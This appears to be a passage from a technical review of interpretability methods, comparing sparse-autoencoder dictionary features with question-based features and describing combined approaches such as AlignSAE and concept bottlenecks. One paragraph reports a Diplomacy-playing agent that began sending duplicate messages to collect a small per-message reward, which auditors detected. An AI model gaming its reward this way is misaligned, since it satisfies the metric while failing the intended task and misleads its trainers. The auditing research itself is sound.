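Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did test people. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other, and generated hypotheses about how its behaviour changed during training. Some hypotheses came from the dictionary features of a reader model, Gemma 3 27B, after a language model had labelled and grouped them. One of these was that the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona with royal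 titles. Others came from a language model that read summaries of the games.

Three people who had worked on the training system rated the hypotheses without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, average helpfulness was 0.90 for the hypotheses from summaries, 0.85 for those from grouped features and 0.63 for those from single features.

In a second study, 32 volunteers saw pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later. They first judged each pair without a hypothesis and then with one. Of the 12 dictionary-based hypotheses, seven raised accuracy and five lowered it. Of the six from summaries, only one raised it.

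The hypothesis that the agent increasingly divided the map into spheres of influence was the most useful, raising accuracy by 52 percentage points. The one about imperial personas raised it by 35 points, while one about diplomacy in foreign languages lowered it by 28, perhaps because several of the pairs contained no foreign language. Yan and colleagues warn that even features that seem helpful "may be worse than useless to humans".

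The average effect was small. Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. The dictionary-based hypotheses raised this by about 9 points on average, and those from summaries lowered it by about 17. The volunteers gave only 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about eight for each hypothesis in each condition, so the figures for single hypotheses are very uncertain. Yan and colleagues also compared every hypothesis with the same overall baseline, so a hypothesis tested on unusually difficult pairs would look harmful. The passages were only 250 tokens long, which puts broad hypotheses about strategy at a disadvantage.

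The expert ratings were nevertheless a poor guide to usefulness, because the highest-rated hypotheses mostly made the volunteers less accurate. Tests with language models were also misleading, so an auditor can't assume that a label that helps a model will help a person. When models judged similar pairs, 26 of 29 grouped hypotheses significantly improved accuracy, and the one about foreign languages raised it by 34 points.

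One finding from dictionary features was easy for a person to check. The agent received a small reward for each message during certain phases of the game, and it had started sending duplicate messages. It had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text matching confirmed both habits, so an auditor wouldn't need to trust the dictionary or its labels.

### Running it again

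Both methods can give repeatable results when run with the same files. A published dictionary and reader model should always give the same values, and so should a fixed list of questions with a trained answer predictor. If a commercial language model answers the questions directly, the answers may change when the company updates or withdraws the model.

Rebuilding either representation from scratch is less predictable. Changing the random seed used to train a dictionary can change many of its features. Question lists vary too, because they depend on random samples of text and on what a language model writes. Oda and colleagues rebuilt Sun and colleagues' system and got 16,419 questions instead of 9,614, partly because they dropped the limit of four per cluster. Two lists can also differ greatly in what they capture while scoring about the same on average. The average retrieval score rose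 only from 30.0 to 30.9, but the score fell from 32.8 to 25.2 on a collection of scientific claims and rose from 47.8 to 55.6 on a collection of arguments.

An outside auditor also needs access to the tools used in the analysis. Jiang and colleagues computed their features through an online service run by Goodfire. According to a February 2026 notice on Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company has deprecated the service and its demonstration page. To repeat the analysis without the service, an auditor would need a copy of the dictionary and enough computing power to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

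### Who controls the list

What goes on the list can change decisions. Shen gave deepseek-v4-flash a short list of the concepts found in each protocol and the outcome each was associated with in past trials. The model's balanced accuracy at predicting trial completion rose from 61.0 to 71.2 per cent. When Shen reversed the outcome listed for every concept, the model still largely followed the list, and its accuracy fell to 42.8 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

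An auditor who writes questions can leave one out, by accident or on purpose. Someone checking the essay detector might never ask whether the essays it flags have traits typical of people writing in a second language. If the list is public, however, critics can point out the gap and add the question. At the price Sun and colleagues paid, the example answers needed to train a predictor cost roughly a third of a cent per question.

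The publisher of a dictionary can leave out features, and a user can't restore them by writing a sentence. In the Goodfire dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used, 4,015 of the 65,536 features have no description. Goodfire says in its description of the dictionary that it removed "toxic features" before release. It explains the policy on its safety page, which lists features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Neither page gives the number removed, so some of the 4,015 may lack descriptions for other reasons.

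Goodfire withheld some features because its service also let users amplify features to steer a model. Safety researchers can request access to the withheld features, but Goodfire evaluates each request, so it also decides who may use them in an audit.

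## Can the two be combined?

Question-specified features cover only what someone thinks to ask about, and the labels on dictionary features are unreliable. Researchers have tried to offset these weaknesses by combining the two methods. They turn dictionary labels into questions, use a written query to choose among features, adjust for known properties before searching for new ones, or reserve part of a dictionary for named concepts.

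### Discover, then ask

This procedure needs a trained dictionary, a collection of texts and an answering model. A labelling model names a feature from some of the texts, and the researcher rewrites the name as a yes/no question. The answering model answers the question for texts not used in the labelling. If its answers agree well enough with the feature's activity, the researcher adds the question to the list, or else rewrites it or drops the feature. HypotheSAEs and Shen's audit of clinical-trial features both use a version of this check.

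Take unit 20,417, the invented feature with the label "health advice". The question is "Does the text give health advice?", and the answering model answers it for 100 new texts on which the feature is active and 100 on which it is not:

| | Answer yes | Answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 84 | 16 |
| Feature inactive | 10 | 90 |

Peng and colleagues describe scoring a label by how well it agrees with the feature's values. The F1 score here is 2 × 84 / (2 × 84 + 16 + 10), or 0.87, which looks good.

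But the feature is active on half of these test texts, and in an ordinary collection it would be active on far fewer. Suppose it is active on 1 per cent of 10,000 texts. At the same rates, the answer is yes for 84 of the 100 active texts and for 990 of the 9,900 others. The F1 score falls to 2 × 84 / (2 × 84 + 16 + 990), or 0.14, and more than nine in ten of the yes answers come from texts on which the feature is inactive. The question may still be useful, but it doesn't describe the feature. The 990 texts can help to correct the question. If most of them are about medicines, while the active texts are about jogging, vitamins and sleep, "Does the text recommend a healthy habit?" would probably fit better. The check should therefore include a sample of texts in which the feature is active as often as it is in ordinary collections.

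When a question replaces a feature, the value comes from the model that answers the question, so it no longer shows what the reader model encodes. This doesn't matter if the aim is to describe texts. Jiang and colleagues, for example, noticed that a feature for role-play in prompts and one for personified objects in replies occurred together more often with each new generation of OpenAI models. They generated 185 new role-play prompts and had a language model judge the replies. Newer models did personify objects more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

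De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, keep the link to the studied model, an image classifier. They train an autoencoder on its activations, and GPT-4.1 names each unit from ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't. They regard the name as "only a hypothesis", so GPT-4.1 judges whether the concept is present in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the unit. They then set the autoencoder aside and train a new layer to predict these judgments from the image classifier's activations. Each concept in this layer is in effect a probe. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the image's class from the concepts.

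Accuracy alone would be a poor test of this system because of *leakage*. With enough concept scores, the final classifier can reconstruct the original activations from them, whatever the concepts mean, so even random words can serve as concept names without much loss of accuracy. De Santis and colleagues therefore compare systems that use the same number of *contributing concepts*, which is the average number needed to make up 95 per cent of the total contribution to a class's score. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the largest three make up 96 per cent, so the number is three. These are the accuracies, in per cent, with an average of five:

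| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| Dictionary, then questions | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Language model's own list (best system) | 69.1 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Dictionary, named automatically (best version) | 48.1 | 43.9 | 60.2 |

The combination loses three to seven points against the original network and beats both methods alone, but neither comparison with a single method is fully controlled. The last row uses the method of *Discover-then-Name* (2024), which gives each dictionary unit the closest name in a large vocabulary and uses the units as the bottleneck. This method works only with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, so it started from a different network. The best list-based system for birds and skin lesions used an object detector to annotate the images, and the detector may be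 less accurate than GPT-4.1. That could also explain part of the large gap in concept prediction on birds, where the new layer predicted its discovered concepts with an AUROC of 0.90 and the list-based system predicted its own concepts with 0.62.

Random words provide a stricter control. On birds, the discovered concepts were more accurate than random words when three to five concepts contributed on average, but the two were about equally accurate at ten or more. The case for the discovered concepts therefore depends on keeping explanations short.

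The names may also be less complete than they look. When GPT-4.1 judged an image, it received both the concept's name and the 25 images that activate the unit most. These examples make a vague name less harmful, but someone who has only the name may judge the image differently. Naming and annotation cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 concepts used for ImageNet.

Some systems filter the names without checking them against activity. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model scores each discovered concept and the system drops those with low scores, including concepts that describe an image's background. This is sensible when building a classifier that should ignore backgrounds, but it would be a mistake in an audit, because an auditor would want to know whether the network relies on them.

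### Ask, then select

A written query can also select the relevant features in a dictionary. Jiang and colleagues use this for *targeted clustering*, which groups texts by a property that the user names. The user supplies a phrase such as "step by step reasoning", and the system keeps the features whose label embeddings are closest to the phrase's embedding (500 features for this phrase). It then measures the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of these features active in both by the number active in at least one. A standard algorithm uses these similarities to group the texts, and a language model describes each group.

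Three invented solutions to maths problems show the effect. Solution A has features for shopping, money and "first … then". Solution B has shopping, money and "so". Solution C has trains, speed and "first … then". With all features included, A and B share two of their four distinct features, a similarity of 0.5, while A and C share one of five, a similarity of 0.2. If we keep only the features for reasoning, A and B have a similarity of 0 and A and C have a similarity of 1, so the solutions are grouped by how they are written instead of by what the problems are about.

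The same thing happened with 1,000 real solutions to school maths problems. The dictionary produced one group that used "first" and "then", one that used connectives such as "so" and "since", and one that went straight to the calculations. An embedding model that accepts instructions grouped the solutions by content (time, money and physical objects), although it was instructed to focus on reasoning style.

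The dictionary follows the request better than the instructed embedding does, but a reader can't always tell its groups apart. Jiang and colleagues had a language model assign each solution to one of the groups based on reasoning, using only the group descriptions. On average over the three groups, it chose the original group for 68 per cent of solutions with the dictionary and 79 per cent with the instructed embedding. For film descriptions grouped by how they portray the characters, the averages over five groups were 40 and 64 per cent. In one of the dictionary's film groups, "a group of people uniting for a common purpose", the model chose the original group for 17 per cent of descriptions, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

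Results were more favourable in a test with known answers, for which Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style. A language model turned each request into several phrases, and the system kept the 100 features closest to each phrase. The dictionary recovered each of the four groupings more accurately than the embeddings, which mostly grouped by topic regardless of the request.

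On real tweets that people had labelled by sentiment or emotion, however, Jiang and colleagues found no combination of query and number of features that recovered the human categories, and the embeddings didn't recover them either. Jiang and colleagues suggest one reason is that a dictionary may have many features for sadness and few for surprise, so the algorithm separates kinds of sadness instead of separating sadness from surprise.

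Selection also depends entirely on the labels, so it misses mislabelled features such as the one for things in Italy. Jiang and colleagues compared targeted clustering only with embeddings, so it is unclear whether it beats question features. An answering model could answer 20 questions about reasoning style for all 1,000 solutions for a few cents, at Sun and colleagues' estimated price for GPT-4o-mini. A language model that had read some of the solutions could probably write the questions.

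### Account for what is known, then search

The adjusted selection methods of Xu and colleagues are useful when a researcher already knows about a property and wants to find what else matters. These methods use a *covariate*, a property the researcher specifies in advance, which can be the answer to a question. For speeches in Congress, the covariate was whether the speech discusses policy or only procedure.

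The first method divides the texts into groups by the covariate and subtracts each group's averages:

z̃ᵢₘ = zᵢₘ − (average of feature m in text i's group)

ỹᵢ = yᵢ − (average outcome in text i's group)

The lasso then selects features from the adjusted values.

Suppose we want to know what distinguishes good maths lessons from poor ones. In 100 lessons the teacher spends a lot of time managing behaviour, and 70 of these lessons are poor. In another 100 the teacher doesn't, and 30 are poor. A feature for handing out materials is active in 60 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, regardless of quality. Overall, it is active in 48 of the 100 poor lessons and 32 of the 100 good ones, so an ordinary lasso might select it. After we subtract each group's average, 0.6 in the first and 0.2 in the second, the feature averages zero in both good and poor lessons and no longer appears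 linked to quality.

This method also gives more weight to texts from rare groups. In the test on bill summaries where social policy was rare, subtracting averages accounted for about half of the improvement over the ordinary lasso, and the weights accounted for the rest. GPT-4.1 also rated how closely the hypotheses matched the true differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method scored 0.73, about the same as a reference procedure that received examples of each true difference.

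Subtraction fails when a difference reverses between groups. For this case, Xu and colleagues add the product of each feature and the covariate to the regression, so that a feature's effect becomes

βz + γzc

where c is 1 for bills before 2011 and 0 afterwards. With β = −1 and γ = 2, the effect is +1 before 2011 and −1 afterwards, although the average over both periods may be zero. Each version helps only with its own problem. On the reversed differences, subtraction with weights had an F1 score of 0.34, and when social policy was rare, the version with products scored 0.21, both slightly below the ordinary lasso. A researcher therefore needs some idea in advance of whether a difference might reverse.

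In these tests, the right version beat both ordinary dictionary selection and direct prompting, but there is little evidence from real speeches. Two experts rated the helpfulness of four hypotheses, two found only by the adjusted method and two found only by the ordinary one. The averages were 3.25 out of 5 for the adjusted method and 2.75 for the ordinary one.

The same idea could apply to a model's activations, although this is a proposal and not something Xu and colleagues tested. An answering model would answer a list of questions about each text. We would fit the best linear reconstruction of the activations from the answers, subtract it, and train a dictionary on the remainder:

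r = x − (Bq + c)

In the earlier example, a model's activations had the form 3a₁u₁ + 2a₂u₂ + 4a₃u₃, for time, dialogue and the first person, and the questions covered only time and dialogue. Subtracting their contribution leaves 4(a₃ − ½)u₃, which is +2 along u₃ for first-person texts and −2 for the rest. This remainder depends only on the first person, so a dictionary trained on it needs no features for time and dialogue. The coverage of the questions also shows in advance how much variation is left to search.

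Wrong answers would complicate this. Suppose that half of the texts mention time, and that the answer to whether a text does so is wrong for a random 10 per cent of texts. The best fit predicts a₁ as 0.9 after a yes and 0.1 after a no. The remainder along u₁ is 0.3 in size where the answer is right and 2.7 where it is wrong. The dictionary might well learn a feature for texts that mention time but were given a no. Errors in the answers would have produced this feature, but its label would be "mentions time", so it would look like a failure of the method.

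Correlated properties cause a subtler problem. If we add the question about the word "I", whose answer matches the first-person trait in 90 per cent of texts, the fit also removes most of that trait. The remainder is strongest in first-person texts without the word "I", such as those written with "we". A feature for these texts would be new relative to the list but a poor guide to how the model represents the first person.

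Regression is also more practical than group averages for long lists of questions, since 20 yes/no questions divide texts into more than a million possible groups. A fair test of the proposal would be to train two dictionaries of equal size, one on the full activations and one on the remainder, and count the reliable features in each that the existing questions can't predict.

### Reserve units for named concepts

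The last approach builds both kinds of feature into one dictionary. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the biographies of 1,000 invented people so that it could answer questions about six facts about each person, such as birth date, university and employer. Their dictionary had 10,000 free units and six reserved units, one for each fact.

They first trained the dictionary only to rebuild activations. They then added three terms to the loss. The *alignment* term makes the correct reserved unit the most active of the six. If its value is z_r, the term is

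L_align = −ln( e^(z_r) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) )

where the sum covers all six reserved units. It is ln 6, or 1.79, when all six are equal and 0.09 when the correct one is 4 and the others are 0. The second term penalises correlation between reserved and free units, so that information about a fact doesn't also end up in the free ones. The third trains a small network to predict the answer's first token from the reserved unit's value.

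In the best layer, the correct unit was the most active for every held-out question, and for 91 per cent of questions with wording absent from training. Yang and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by adding a different reserved unit's direction to its activations. For example, when asked for someone's birth date, the model named the person's university instead. This worked in 84.7 per cent of attempts at the best strength and in 23 per cent at five times that strength. The abstract reports 94.8 per cent, but the paper lists 154 failures among 1,000 attempts, which fits 84.7 per cent. In three quarters of the failures, the model gave the right kind of answer but the wrong one, such as a different university.

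Units could be used to read a fact without being able to control it, and the reverse. Without the penalty on correlation, the correct unit was still the most active for 69 per cent of newly worded questions, but attempts to change the answer succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. Without the answer-prediction term, the units matched their facts no better than chance, yet attempts to change the answer still succeeded 72 per cent of the time with a much stronger intervention.

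In a harder task, the model had to follow two relations in a row, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 possible relations. The correct reserved unit was the most active at every step, but a linear probe also identified the relation almost perfectly. The combined dictionary was slightly better than either method alone, but only at changing the model's answer. This worked in 7.9 per cent of attempts with the reserved units, compared with at most 2.7 per cent with an ordinary dictionary of the same design. The probe's directions also did worse.

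Yang and colleagues tested a larger set of 91 relations from a database of facts. The correct unit was the most active for 98.7 per cent of training examples and 75.7 per cent of examples with new wording or people. Guessing would be right about 1 per cent of the time. They say the match between units and concepts comes from the supervised training and need not reflect how the model organises the information. A reserved unit, like a probe, therefore shows that the model encodes something, but not that the model has a separate unit for it.

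Supervision's effect on reconstruction is unclear. Yang and colleagues report a much larger error in the best layer than in the first, but activations differ between layers, so the comparison doesn't measure that effect. They also found that the reconstruction error was 61 per cent higher when they skipped the unsupervised stage of training.

Other designs differ mainly in how much they specify in advance. *CASL* (2026) keeps an image generator's trained dictionary unchanged and learns a linear map from its features to human concepts. *Concept-SAE* (2025) trains named and free features side by side in vision models, and supervises both whether a concept is present and where it appears in the image. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) specifies the whole concept structure beforehand, which leaves little room for discovery. In *Sparse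 Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) fix a few concepts with labels for fewer than 0.1 per cent of examples per concept and let training arrange the rest. In small autoencoders, they could then delete a concept such as "red" with little effect on unrelated ones.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the concepts that a dictionary lacks. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 units on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, then gave each unit the best-fitting name from a list. For two lists of concepts relevant to ImageNet, 27 and 45 per cent of the names were not the best fit for any unit. These figures probably overstate how many concepts are missing, because each unit gets only one name, so a concept can seem absent when a near-synonym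 fits slightly better.

They deleted the units with the lowest combined scores for interpretability and steering, kept 30,000, and added new units for the missing concepts. CLIP's own scores for how well each concept matches an image served as the training labels, so nobody had to annotate anything. These are the average scores when the dictionary steers LLaVA, a model that describes images:

| Units | Interpretability | Steering |
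|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original units that were kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New units for named concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Combined dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The combined dictionary clearly beats the original, but nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting poor units, since the kept units alone score almost the same as the combination. The new units are easier to interpret but slightly worse for steering, so their main benefit is that the user can choose what they represent.

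Deletion can also hinder discovery by removing units for concepts that nobody had thought to name. The interpretability score measures how well a unit matches a name on the list, so these units are likely to score poorly, and the procedure removes any that also steer weakly.
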